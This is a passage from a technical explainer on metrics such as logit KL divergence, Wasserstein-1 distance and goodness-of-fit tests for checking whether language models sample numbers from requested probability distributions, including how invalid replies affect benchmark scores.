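| Llama-3.2-3B-it | up to 3 | 0.788 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | up to 3 | 0.743 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Digit grouping accounts for most of the gap between the two groups of models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.29 higher than Qwen3-14B, and the tokenisers alone would produce a difference of about 0.27. The Llama models are still somewhat further from their estimate, but the same whole-answer error is also larger per position when it is spread over fewer positions. A rougher calculation for the 12 families held out of training gives about 0.27 for single digits and 0.43 for grouped digits. The measured scores were 0.314 for Qwen3-14B and 0.468 for GPT-OSS-20B.

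If thinning causes most of the remaining logit KL, further training should hardly reduce it even when the samples improve. GPT-OSS-20B fits this prediction. Baldelli and colleagues extended its soft-target fine-tuning from 189 to 2,016 steps, and on the unseen parameter settings its normalised W1 fell from 0.064 to 0.034 while its logit KL went from 0.762 to 0.766. Qwen3-14B was similar, with W1 falling from 0.074 to 0.044 and logit KL only from 0.459 to 0.446.

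The estimates are not strict lower limits, because a model that had learned which numbers were on the list could score lower, even zero. But the list depends on the exact quantiles of each target, so for new parameters the model would have to infer the list from the prompt. A model seems unlikely to learn to do that, and there is no obvious reason to want it to.

Thinning also makes scores hard to compare across targets, since a perfect sampler would score about 0 on a binomial distribution and 1.2 on the log-normal one. Calculating q from CDF differences instead of a thinned list would remove this problem. Reporting the total per answer would largely remove the effect of the tokeniser. Baldelli and colleagues already do something similar when they test the models on ordinary text, reporting bits per byte as well as a per-token measure.

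### Whether a prompt can produce the required probabilities

A high score could also mean that no prompt would make the model produce the target probabilities. To study this, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, chose a target distribution over the whole vocabulary and kept the model's weights fixed while searching for a prompt that brought its next-token distribution as close to the target as possible. They again measured closeness by KL divergence from the target to the model. They tried prompts made of real tokens and prompts made of five freely adjustable vectors, which needn't correspond to any text. The vectors generally worked better.

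How hard a target was to match depended on its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. In GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama models, targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to match than those in between. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so pretraining doesn't explain it. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax, but don't establish the cause. Among targets with moderate entropy, those in which a few tokens were far more probable than the rest were easier to match, as were those produced by a language model, even a different one with a different tokeniser.

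Number targets need not be especially hard by this standard. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.3 bits, while the maximum for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is about 17 bits. Groups of three digits are less clearly easy, since a thousand equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 10 bits. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, which uses such groups, came close to the estimate for a perfect sampler after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result doesn't prove that a prompt could have achieved the same, but it does make an architectural barrier unlikely. Similarly, an optimised set of vectors doesn't show that a model will respond correctly to a request in plain English.

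### Where the test cannot be used

Calculating D(p) requires the model's probability for every token that the trie allows at that position. This is straightforward for the 12 models in the benchmark, because their weights are public. A hosted service that returns only text does not provide these probabilities. Some services also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but these help little because the omitted tokens are often those that contribute most to the divergence.

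If a service can report the probability of a text that the tester supplies, the tester can instead draw answers from the target and average the negative logarithm of the model's probability for each. This noisier method estimates the cross-entropy, which equals the whole-answer KL divergence plus the target's entropy. The target's entropy is known, so the tester can subtract it to estimate the KL divergence.

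The published scores are for the models at temperature 1. Baldelli and colleagues leave logit KL out of their temperature experiments because changing the sampling temperature doesn't affect it. An application that uses a temperature of 0.5 samples from a different distribution, which a tester could score by dividing the logits by 0.5 before calculating D(p). Top-k and top-p are harder to account for because they set some probabilities to exactly zero. If they remove even one token that has nonzero probability under the target, the divergence becomes infinite.

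Models that reason before they answer present the hardest case. The probability of an answer *y* is then a sum over all possible reasoning traces *z*:

π(y) = Σ π(z) × π(y | z)

There are too many possible reasoning traces to list, and averaging the KL divergences of individual traces gives the wrong result. Suppose the target is uniform over 10, 11, 20 and 21. A model's reasoning selects each value equally often, and the model then gives the selected value a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The divergence from the target is 2.08 nats for every trace, so the average is also 2.08. Over all traces, however, each value has a probability of exactly 0.25, so the true divergence is zero.

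The same difficulty arises with String Seed of Thought, Misaki and Akiba's prompting method, in which the model writes a random string and then reasons from it to an answer. Baldelli and colleagues report its valid rate and W1 but no logit KL. One could estimate π(y) by sampling many traces and averaging the answer probabilities. But if the reasoning in each trace leads to a single value, those probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, and their average is roughly how often the model gives each answer.

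## Wasserstein-1 distance on collected samples

Calculating W1 requires only the numbers in a model's replies, so it also works for the hosted services and reasoning models that logit KL can't be used on.

### Three formulas for one distance

A transport plan π specifies how much probability to move from each value *x* to each value *y* so that one distribution becomes the other. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

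W1 = min Σ π(x, y) × |x − y|

where the minimum is over all such plans, and the sum becomes an integral for continuous distributions. In the four-value example, the target gives 10, 11, 20 and 21 a probability of 0.25 each, while the model that gets the first digit wrong gives them 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. One cheapest plan moves 0.2 from 10 to 20 and 0.2 from 11 to 21. Each move covers a distance of 10, so W1 = 2 + 2 = 4.0.

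For single numbers, nobody has to search for the best plan, because two direct formulas give its cost:

W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx = ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

F and G are the two CDFs, F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ are their quantile functions, and *u* runs from 0 to 1. The first formula holds because at least |F(x) − G(x)| of the probability has to cross the point *x*, and adding up the crossings gives the total distance travelled. Here the gap is 0.2 between 10 and 11, 0.4 over the nine units from 11 to 20, and 0.2 between 20 and 21, so the area is 0.2 + 3.6 + 0.2 = 4.0, as before.

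The second formula measures the same area in horizontal strips instead of vertical ones. It pairs the lowest part of one distribution with the lowest part of the other, and so on upwards. No other pairing gives a smaller total distance. For example, moving the values 1 and 5 to 2 and 6 takes a total distance of 1 + 1 = 2 with the ordered pairing and 5 + 3 = 8 with the crossed one.

W1 has the same unit as the numbers, and the means of the two distributions can't differ by more than W1. In the example, the means are 15.5 and 11.5, and they differ by exactly W1 because all the probability moves in the same direction.

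### From replies to a score

Baldelli and colleagues use the quantile formula. They collect 1,000 replies per prompt, keep the *N* that parse as valid numbers, sort them, and calculate

W1 = (1/N) Σ | x₍ᵢ₎ − F*⁻¹((i − 0.5)/N) |

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest sample and F*⁻¹ is the target's quantile function. Each sample stands for a share 1/N of the probability. The *i*-th share runs from (i − 1)/N to i/N, and (i − 0.5)/N is its midpoint.

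Suppose a model answers the prompt for a standard Gaussian five times, with 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0 and 0.7.

| i | Sorted sample | (i − 0.5)/5 | Target quantile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The gaps add up to 2.26, so W1 is about 0.45. Most of this distance comes from the lowest values, because the model produced too few negative numbers.

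The exact distance between these five points and the Gaussian is 0.54. The estimator gives a smaller value because it replaces each fifth of the target with a single point. This error is negligible for larger samples. For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], it is at most 1/(4N), or 0.00025 for 1,000 samples.

### A perfect sampler also scores above zero

A thousand true random draws never match the target exactly, so even a perfect sampler has a positive W1. The size of this noise floor follows from the area formula. At any point *x*, the share of *N* independent draws that fall at or below *x* varies around F(x) with variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/N, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Integrating over *x* gives

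expected W1 ≈ (0.80 / √N) × ∫ √( F(x)(1 − F(x)) ) dx

For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], F(x) = x, and the curve √(x(1 − x)) is a half-circle with diameter 1. Its area is π/8, or 0.393. With 1,000 draws, the floor is 0.80 × 0.393 / 31.6, or about 0.010. Baldelli and colleagues divide W1 by the distance between the target's 5% and 95% quantiles, which is 0.9 here. This raises the floor to 0.011.

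The same method gives approximate floors for other targets. For the log-normal distribution, the calculation uses exact binomial deviations in the far tail, where the normal approximation is inaccurate.

| Target, 1,000 draws | Expected W1 of a perfect sampler | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
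| Log-normal, μ = 2.5, σ = 2 | 20 | 0.06 |

The lowest normalised score that Baldelli and colleagues report for a trained model is a median of 0.034 across distribution families. This is about three times the floor for the first three targets, so most of the error probably comes from the model rather than from finite sampling.

The floor falls as 1/√N, so it was twice as high when Baldelli and colleagues tested String Seed of Thought with 250 replies per prompt as it would be with 1,000. Excluding invalid outputs also raises the floor. If only 3% of 1,000 replies are valid, the score is computed from about 30 numbers, and the normalised floor for the uniform distribution is 0.06.

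The 1/√N rate also requires tails that aren't too heavy. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) restates a result by Bobkov and Ledoux that the rate holds if and only if the integral in the formula above is finite. This requires a finite variance, and slightly more than a finite variance is sufficient. Convergence can be slower for heavier tails. If moments are finite up to order 1.5, *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) guarantees a rate of only N^(−1/3), so halving the noise could take eight times as many samples instead of four.

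*UnpredictaBench* (2026) tries to remove the floor from the score. It calculates W1 between the model's samples and an equal number of samples from the target by pairing them in sorted order. It then pools the two sets, splits the pool at random 999 times, and calculates W1 for each split. The average of these values estimates the distance that chance alone would produce, and the benchmark subtracts it from the measured W1. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the 999 values gives a z-score, which is near zero if the two sets are indistinguishable.

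Subtracting the noise works well when the model is close to the target but can overcorrect when it isn't. If a model's numbers are all far too high, its CDF lies below the target's almost everywhere, and random deviations widen the gap in some places and narrow it in others. These deviations cancel on average, so the raw W1 has almost no upward bias, and the subtraction makes the model look slightly better than it is.

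### The Cauchy distribution

The exact W1 between any finite set of samples and a Cauchy target is infinite, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean. In the far upper tail, the target's probability of exceeding *x* is roughly its scale divided by π*x*. Above the largest collected sample, the samples' CDF equals 1, so the gap between the two CDFs is this tail probability. It shrinks only as 1/*x*, so the area between the CDFs, which is W1, is infinite. W1 therefore can't distinguish a perfect sampler from a model that always outputs the same number.

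The estimator still returns a finite number because the highest quantile it uses is at (N − 0.5)/N. For a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 1, and 1,000 samples, that quantile is about 637. In one run out of ten, the largest of 1,000 exact draws from this distribution exceeds 3,000, which adds at least (3,000 − 637) / 1,000, or about 2.4, to W1. With 10,000 draws, both the quantile and the typical extremes are ten times larger, so dividing by 10,000 gives 2.4 again. Adding samples therefore doesn't stabilise the score, and its expected value is infinite at every sample size.

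A better choice of points wouldn't help much. *Approximation rate in Wasserstein distance of probability measures on the real line* (2020) studies how well *N* fixed points can represent a distribution. Even the best points reach an error of order 1/√N only if the probability beyond ±*x* falls at least as fast as 1/*x*². A Cauchy distribution doesn't meet this condition because its probability beyond ±*x* falls as 1/*x*.

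Both main benchmarks nevertheless include a Cauchy target and report W1 for it. Zhao and colleagues do so even though they state next to their W1 formula that it requires a finite mean. In their results for GPT-5.2 in batch generation, the Cauchy score of 5.4 is about half of the total over all 15 distributions. The mean W1 for the eight distributions in their most complex tier is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.55 without the Cauchy one. Their conclusion that W1 rises with complexity therefore rests partly on a target for which W1 isn't meaningful. Leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of ranks would give a stable score but wouldn't test the tails.

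A single extreme reply from the model can also dominate W1 when the target distribution is well-behaved. When asked 1,000 times for a number from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the untrained GPT-OSS-20B once returned a value of order 10³¹. The other 999 replies had practically no influence on W1 for that prompt.

### Categories and order

W1 requires a meaningful distance between outcomes. Baldelli and colleagues apply it to a categorical distribution over the outcomes 1 to 6. Moving a probability of 0.1 from outcome 1 to outcome 2 gives a W1 of 0.1, while moving it to outcome 6 gives 0.5. This difference makes sense if the outcomes are quantities, but if they are labels for, say, six colours, the two errors are equally serious, and renumbering the colours would change the score.

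Total variation distance avoids this, and Baldelli and colleagues use it for the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. It equals W1 when every pair of different outcomes is a distance of 1 apart. It also has a noise floor. With four equally likely positions and 1,000 questions, a perfect sampler would average 0.022. After soft-target fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.061, but only 212 of its questions were usable, and a perfect sampler would average 0.047 on that many.

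W1 also doesn't depend on the order of the samples, because calculating it starts with sorting them. The earlier list that repeats the digits 0 to 9 a hundred times has a W1 of zero. This is a minor limitation for independent requests, but in batch generation a very low score can be a warning sign. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's batch of coin flips with a 0.7 probability of heads had a W1 of 0.00004, while independent flips would average about 0.012. The model may have kept count as it wrote. One result doesn't prove this, because 1,000 independent flips of that coin give exactly 700 heads about 3% of the time. A tester would have to look at the sequence, for example to see whether each value helps predict the next.

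### Pass-or-fail tests

W1 measures the size of a model's error but doesn't determine whether the model passes, so Zhao and colleagues also use two classical goodness-of-fit tests. Each produces a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate from the target at least as much as the model did. They count a model as passing if its p-value is above 0.01.

For continuous targets they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, whose statistic is the largest vertical gap between two CDFs. They compare 1,000 samples from the model with 1,000 reference samples from numerical software, and at these sample sizes the model fails if the gap exceeds about 0.073. Comparing the model's samples directly with the target's known CDF would lower the threshold to 0.051, because it would remove the noise from the reference samples.

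For discrete targets they use the **chi-square test**. If a category has an observed count O and an expected count E, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a model places the correct answer at A, B, C and D in 28%, 25%, 25% and 22% of 1,000 questions. The expected count is 250 for each position, so χ² = (30² + 30²) / 250 = 7.2, which is below the threshold of 11.3 for four categories, and the model passes. With the same percentages in 10,000 questions, χ² would be 72 and the model would fail, even though total variation is 0.03 in both cases.

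The KS test also becomes stricter as the number of samples grows. If a model draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.125 instead of 0, the largest gap between the true CDFs is 0.05. The model would usually pass with 1,000 samples on each side and almost certainly fail with 10,000, where the threshold is 0.023. Its W1 would stay near 0.125. A pass means only that the test detected no error at that sample size. Language models are unlikely to match a target perfectly, so nearly all would fail with enough samples.

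Test results also depend on the number of distributions tested and the significance threshold. A perfect sampler tested on 15 distributions at the 0.01 level would fail at least one test in about one of every seven audits. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raised Kimi-K2's batch pass rate from 13% to 33%, though most models' rates hardly changed. The p-values also assume independent draws, but samples in a batch aren't independent, so a batch can pass because the model balanced the values in its list.

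The KS test and W1 can lead to very different conclusions about the same samples. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4o's batch passed the KS test for a standard Gaussian with a W1 of 1.9, while Gemma-3-27B failed at a temperature of 1 with a W1 of only 0.15. A few absurd values in GPT-4o's batch probably explain this. A single value of 1,900 among 1,000 good samples would add about 1.9 to W1 but change the CDF by at most 0.001. The KS test is therefore safe to use on a Cauchy target, but it can miss errors that would badly distort an average.

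*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* uses the chi-square test for all discrete tasks, on the grounds that KS and W1 are designed for continuous distributions. This is right for unordered categories but too strict for counts. W1 also works for integers, as the four-value example shows. Unlike the chi-square statistic, it takes into account how far apart values are, so it is larger for a model that answers 12 instead of 5 than for one that answers 6 instead of 5.

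### KL divergence from histograms

Zhao and colleagues also report a KL divergence, which they calculate by comparing a histogram of the collected numbers with the target's. Unlike the logit KL in the previous section, this divergence is taken from the model's samples to the target, so a bin with no samples doesn't make it infinite.

The divergence depends heavily on the number of bins. For 1,000 perfect draws from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the expected divergence is about 0.005 nats with 10 bins, 0.05 with 100 and 0.57 with 1,000. But wide bins hide errors. A model that answers only 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each equally often, has a divergence of zero with 10 bins and 2.30 nats with 100. W1 doesn't require bins, and for this model it is 0.025.

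*UnpredictaBench* replaces the bins with smooth curves. It places a small Gaussian bump on each sample, adds up the bumps in each set, and evaluates the two resulting curves at 512 points. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds ln 2, even if the two distributions don't overlap. The result now depends on the width of the bumps instead of the width of the bins. Extreme values remain a problem because the 512 points must span the full range of both sets. If one reply is a million, the points lie more than 2,000 apart, and nearly all the other samples may fall between two of them.

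### Beyond single numbers

When a prompt asks for several related numbers, testing each one separately isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs (X, Y) from a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.5. In batch generation, all three models' Y values passed the KS test overall but failed it among pairs with a positive X, where W1 was between 0.29 and 0.53. A model that sampled X and Y independently, each from its correct distribution, would have a W1 of 0.40 for those pairs.

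W1 extends to pairs and longer lists, using ordinary distance between points, but sorting no longer finds the optimal transport plan, and the noise falls much more slowly as the number of samples *N* grows. *A note on L¹-Convergence of the Empiric Minimizer for unbounded functions* (2023) gives the general rate as N^(−1/d) in *d* dimensions, when *d* is at least three and the tails are light enough. In ten dimensions, halving the noise would take about 1,000 times as many samples.

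**Sliced Wasserstein distance** avoids the sorting problem by projecting all points onto a line, calculating the one-dimensional distance there, and averaging over many randomly chosen lines. It can detect a missing correlation because correlation changes the variance of the projected points. For example, when projected onto the diagonal of the (X, Y) plane, pairs with correlation 0.5 have a variance of 1.5, compared with 1 for independent pairs.

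*SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole texts. A fixed language model turns each text into a cloud of vectors, one per token, so a collection of texts becomes a collection of clouds. The method projects each cloud onto a line, describes the result by its quantile function, and then projects that function to a single number. It compares two collections by sorting these numbers, and averages over many choices of both projections. It uses Wasserstein-2, which squares the distances and so gives large ones more weight.

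An older measure, MAUVE, groups texts into clusters and compares how many fall into each. Kornhardt and colleagues found that its score changes with the number of samples and clusters, much as histogram KL changes with the number of bins. Their distance avoids clustering, but it depends on the language model that supplies the vectors and needs a set of texts drawn from the target distribution. Real survey answers could serve as that set for simulated respondents, but for "Tell me a random city" someone would first have to decide how often each city should appear.

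## Invalid and unparseable outputs

A tester has to discard every reply that doesn't contain a usable number before calculating W1. The score therefore depends on which replies count as usable and on how the tester handles the rest.

### What can go wrong with a reply

Suppose the prompt asks for one number from a Poisson distribution with mean 4, whose possible values are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model may refuse, put the number in a sentence, or write a number that a simple parser can't read, such as a fraction. It may also give a number that the distribution can't produce, such as −2, or a possible value in an unexpected format.

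Baldelli and colleagues describe their validity rule in two ways. Where they describe the prompts, a reply is valid if it parses as a finite number after any reasoning is removed. In their main results, it must also lie in the target's support, the set of values the distribution can produce.

| Reply | Problem | Finite-number rule | In-support rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't pick numbers at random." | Refusal | Invalid | Invalid |
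| "The number is 3." | Prose around a number | Invalid | Invalid |
| "7/2" or "3.1.4" | Malformed number | Invalid | Invalid |
| "-2" or "3.7" | Outside the support | Valid | Invalid |
| "3.00000" or "3e0" | Unexpected format | Valid, read as 3 | Valid, read as 3 |

The last row is harmless for W1, although an unexpected format can greatly increase logit KL. Implausibly large whole numbers also satisfy both rules, because a Poisson distribution has no upper limit.

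A more lenient parser could search each reply for a number and accept replies such as "The number is 3." But if the reply is "A random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 4 is 3", a parser that takes the first number would return the mean, 4, instead of the sample, 3. Rejecting replies with extra text is reasonable because the prompt requests only the number.

In batch generation, one failure can invalidate the whole sample. Zhao and colleagues warn the model in their batch prompt that an output with the wrong number of values is invalid. When they raised GPT-4o's temperature to 1.2, its lists for the exponential, Student's t and logistic distributions were garbled in all five attempts, so those three targets have no score. If each value had been requested independently, a garbled reply would have lost only one value out of a thousand.

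Valid outputs are harder to define for words than for numbers. Baldelli and colleagues also tested their models on tasks by Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which a model names, for example, a fruit, an occupation or a baby name, and each reply is checked against a fixed list. After soft-target fine-tuning, the share of Qwen3-14B's replies that were on the lists fell from about 80% to 65%. The invalid replies were errors in four of the six categories, but the lists for the other two are incomplete, so some of the replies counted as invalid there were good answers.

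### Why the choice of rule matters

The two rules agree for a Gaussian target, since every finite number is in its support, but they can produce quite different scores for the same replies when the target has a restricted support.

A model asked to sample a fair coin, coded as 0 and 1, might answer "0" 40% of the time, "1" 40% of the time and "0.5" the other 20%, perhaps because it repeats the parameter from the prompt. The finite-number rule gives a valid rate of 100% and a W1 of 0.1, while the in-support rule gives a valid rate of 80% and a W1 of zero.

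The published valid rates seem to fit the in-support rule better. After hard-target fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B-it gave valid answers 99.1% of the time for training families with new parameters, but only 60.1% of the time for the 12 held-out families. The model more likely wrote decimals where the target allows only integers than returned to prose for certain distributions, because it had just learned to write only numbers. Five of the held-out families are integer-valued, so a model that always made this mistake on those five, and made no other mistakes, would have a valid rate of 58%.

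For W1, the finite-number rule seems preferable. If a model answers 0.5 to a coin flip, W1 can measure how far off the answer is, whereas the in-support rule excludes the error from the distance. A tester can still report the share of out-of-support values separately.

### W1 describes only the valid answers

Let *r* be the valid rate and π(x) the probability that the model gives a valid reply with value *x*. The collected samples follow the conditional distribution π(x) / r. If a model refuses 90% of requests for a fair coin flip, answers "0" 5% of the time and answers "1" 5% of the time, its W1 is zero, apart from sampling noise.

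Invalid replies affect how models rank in the benchmark. On the held-out families, the untrained Qwen3-0.6B has a normalised W1 of 0.313, slightly better than the untrained 1.7B, 4B and 8B models (0.356, 0.332 and 0.322), but only 9.5% of its replies are valid, compared with 85% to 93% for the larger models. At a temperature of 0.5, its W1 falls to 0.244, with 6.2% of replies valid. Soft-target fine-tuning gives a similar W1 of 0.237, but with 74.9% of replies valid.

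Discarding replies can also make a model look worse. Suppose a model samples perfectly from a standard Gaussian but writes negative numbers with a typographic minus sign, and the parser accepts only a hyphen. The parser then discards every negative value, and W1 is 0.80, or 0.24 after normalisation. That is about what the untrained Gemma-3-27B-it scores on the held-out families, but here the parser causes all of the error. Reading a sample of the rejected replies before trusting a score can catch such problems.

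A high rate of valid outputs doesn't guarantee a good fit to the target distribution either. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, 2025) reports that, whatever probabilities a prompt implies, GPT-4o-mini often picks the first of two options and Llama-3.1-8B the second.

### A perfect score from almost no answers

The most extreme case in the benchmark is Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 5. Its W1 on the held-out families is 0.000, better than any fine-tuned model's, but its valid rate rounds to 0.0%. Baldelli and colleagues sent each of 36 prompts 1,000 times, so fewer than 18 of the 36,000 replies were valid.

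A model can easily score zero when only one of its replies is valid. With *N* = 1, the W1 formula compares that reply with the target's quantile at (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5, which is the median. A Poisson distribution with mean 4 has a median of 4, so if the only valid reply is "4", the estimated W1 is zero. But the true distance between that distribution and a model that always answers 4 is 1.56, or 0.22 after normalisation.

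At such a high temperature the tokens are almost random, so the few replies that parse are probably very short, such as a single digit. Several targets have a small whole number as their median, such as 1 for a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9, or 0 for a truncated Gaussian centred on 0.

Baldelli and colleagues point out that there are essentially no valid outputs in this case. A benchmark could prevent such scores by not reporting W1 below a minimum number of valid samples. It could base that minimum on the formula's own error, which for a uniform target on [0, 1] could be as large as 0.25 with one sample but no more than 0.0025 with 100.

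### When no reply is valid

If *N* is zero, W1 is undefined because there is nothing to average. Baldelli and colleagues leave out the affected prompt and average the remaining scores within each distribution family. They report the median across families only if every family has at least one score.

Leaving out prompts that got no valid answers can improve a model's average score. Each held-out family has three prompts, and lower scores are better. If a model scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the family average is 0.3. If it gives no valid answer to the third prompt, the average improves to 0.1.

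The published tables don't apply the rule for missing families consistently. In the test on unseen parameter settings, each family has only one prompt, so a single prompt without valid replies should make the whole score undefined. The comparison with String Seed of Thought follows this rule and shows a dash for the untrained Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B-it. The main results instead list scores of 0.734, 0.232, 0.268 and 0.631 for the same four checkpoints, presumably medians over the families that had valid replies. The zero for Qwen3-4B at temperature 5 may also leave out some families, because its 95% interval is 0.00 to 0.00, which would be surprising if all 12 had contributed.

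The chance of an undefined score also depends on how many replies the tester collects. If one reply in a thousand is valid on average, the chance of getting no valid replies is 37% with 1,000 requests and 78% with 250, the number used for String Seed of Thought. With that method, Qwen3-8B had a valid rate of 7.6% on six of the held-out families but no score, because at least one family had no valid replies. Gemma-3-4B-it had a valid rate of 8.5% and a score of about 39 million.

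Because the benchmark takes a median across families, a tester can instead treat a family without valid replies as infinitely bad and calculate the median as usual. With 24 families, the median stays finite as long as no more than 11 have failed, and a failure can never improve it.

### Counting failures in the multiple-choice test

Total variation distance can include invalid outputs directly because it needs no distance between outcomes. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest example. They asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, and to distribute the correct answer evenly among A, B, C and D. All six models failed a chi-square test. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, while GPT-4o chose B in 46.8% and D in 5.5%.

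Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test on their 12 models and also measured how many questions parsed. Their parser rejects a reply if the question, any of the four options or the correct answer (A to D) is missing, duplicated or malformed. They report the total variation distance from an even split among parseable questions, and a joint distance over all 1,000 attempts that counts "unparseable" as a fifth outcome with a target probability of zero.

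| Model | Version | Parse rate | Distance among parseable questions | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Untrained | 100% | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Soft-target | 21.2% | 0.061 | 0.788 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hard-target | 35.1% | 0.072 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 99.9% | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-4B | Soft-target | 100% | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | Untrained | 19.7% | 0.209 | 0.803 |
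| Gemma-3-1B-it | Hard-target | 94.0% | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Untrained | 47.6% | 0.374 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Soft-target | 0.0% | undefined | 1.000 |

After soft-target fine-tuning, almost four fifths of GPT-OSS-20B's questions no longer parsed, so its joint distance rose from 0.166 to 0.788, even though the balance among its parseable questions improved greatly. The joint distance also captures Gemma-3-1B-it's rise in parse rate from 20% to 94%, while its balance among parseable questions hardly changed.

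To see how the two distances are related, let *r* be the parse rate and s₁ to s₄ the shares of the four letters among parseable questions. Total variation equals 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, where the overlap at each outcome is the smaller of its two probabilities. Therefore

distance among parseable questions: d = 1 − Σ min(1/4, sₖ)

joint distance: J = 1 − Σ min(1/4, r × sₖ)

The fifth outcome adds nothing to the overlap, because its target probability is zero. If all questions parse, *r* is 1 and J = d. If the letters are perfectly balanced, each sₖ is 1/4 and J = 1 − r. One formula covers both cases:

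J = 1 − r × (1 − d)

In general, this formula gives only an upper limit on the joint distance. For GPT-OSS-20B after soft-target fine-tuning, it gives 1 − 0.212 × 0.939 = 0.801, slightly more than the reported 0.788. The formula counts a letter as too frequent if it exceeds a quarter of the parseable questions, but the joint distance does so only if the letter exceeds a quarter of all attempts, which no letter can do when only 21% of attempts parse.

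The joint distance is therefore 1 − *r* whenever *r* is at most 1/4, regardless of the letters. GPT-OSS-20B would have scored 0.788 even if the correct answer had been C in all 212 usable questions.

The joint distance can also miss parsing failures. A model that always puts the correct answer at C has a joint distance of 0.75 whether all its questions parse or only half do, because the lost questions all had the answer C, which was already too common. The parse rate is still needed to tell these cases apart.

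Which distance matters more depends on how malformed questions are handled. A test publisher who discards them and asks again would get a nearly balanced set from the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, but would need about 4.7 requests per usable question. In a system that uses every reply, most questions would be malformed.

### Ways to include invalid outputs in W1

W1 has no obvious equivalent of the fifth outcome, because a refusal has no position on the number line. There are several ways to handle invalid outputs, and they can rank models differently. Suppose the target is uniform on [0, 1]. Model C gives valid answers to 20% of requests, with a normalised W1 of 0.05. Model D always gives valid answers, with a normalised W1 of 0.15.

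**Reporting the valid rate beside W1** is the usual practice and lets readers see both results. It ranks two models only when one is at least as good as the other on both figures, which isn't the case for these two.

**A fixed penalty** *c* for each invalid reply gives a single score, r × W1 + (1 − r) × c. With a penalty of 1, model C scores 0.81 and model D wins easily. With a penalty of 0.1, model C scores 0.09 and wins. The ranking changes at a penalty of 0.175, and nothing in the mathematics determines the right value. The penalty also has to be larger than the model's typical error, or refusing becomes better than answering. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B-it, for example, has a normalised W1 of 5.2 on the held-out families, so with a penalty of 1 it would improve its score by refusing more often. (With total variation in place of W1 and a penalty of 1, this score is the same as the upper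 limit for the joint distance above.)

**Bounds** remove the need to choose a penalty. The tester calculates the lowest and highest W1 that the model could have scored if its invalid replies had been valid numbers. Model C's missing replies might have filled the gaps in its distribution almost perfectly, or they might all have been at one end of the interval, so its score could lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.45. Model D's score of 0.15 falls inside that range, so the bounds don't show which model is better. This is the most cautious approach, and it favours models with high valid rates because their bounds are narrow. It doesn't work for targets such as the Gaussian, where a missing reply could have been arbitrarily large, making the upper bound infinite.

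**Resampling** means repeating each request until the reply is valid. The samples still follow the conditional distribution, so model C ranks first with 0.05, but every model has the same number of samples and therefore a comparable noise floor. Each valid number takes 1/r requests on average, which is five for model C and would be more than 2,000 for Qwen3-4B at temperature 5. Resampling is the right test for an application that also retries, provided that the tester reports the number of requests.

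**Constrained decoding** prevents invalid replies. At each step, the software removes all tokens that can't lead to a valid number and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The valid rate is 100% by construction, but the result can differ greatly from resampling. In the four-value example, where 10, 11, 20 and 21 should each have a probability of 0.25, suppose a model starts with "1" or "2" equally often. After "1" it writes 0 or 1 equally often. After "2" it writes a digit other than 0 or 1 nine times out of ten, which gives an invalid answer such as 25, and otherwise chooses equally between 0 and 1.

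Resampling discards most answers that start with "2", so 10 and 11 make up 91% of the valid samples and W1 is 4.1. Constrained decoding allows only 0 or 1 after "2", which corrects the model's mistake. All four values then come out equally often, and W1 is zero. Constrained decoding would also produce numbers from a model that refuses nearly every request, by sampling from the small probabilities the model gives to digits. It is therefore a good test for a system that will use the same constraint, but a poor guide to how the model answers without it.

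## Making scores comparable across distribution families

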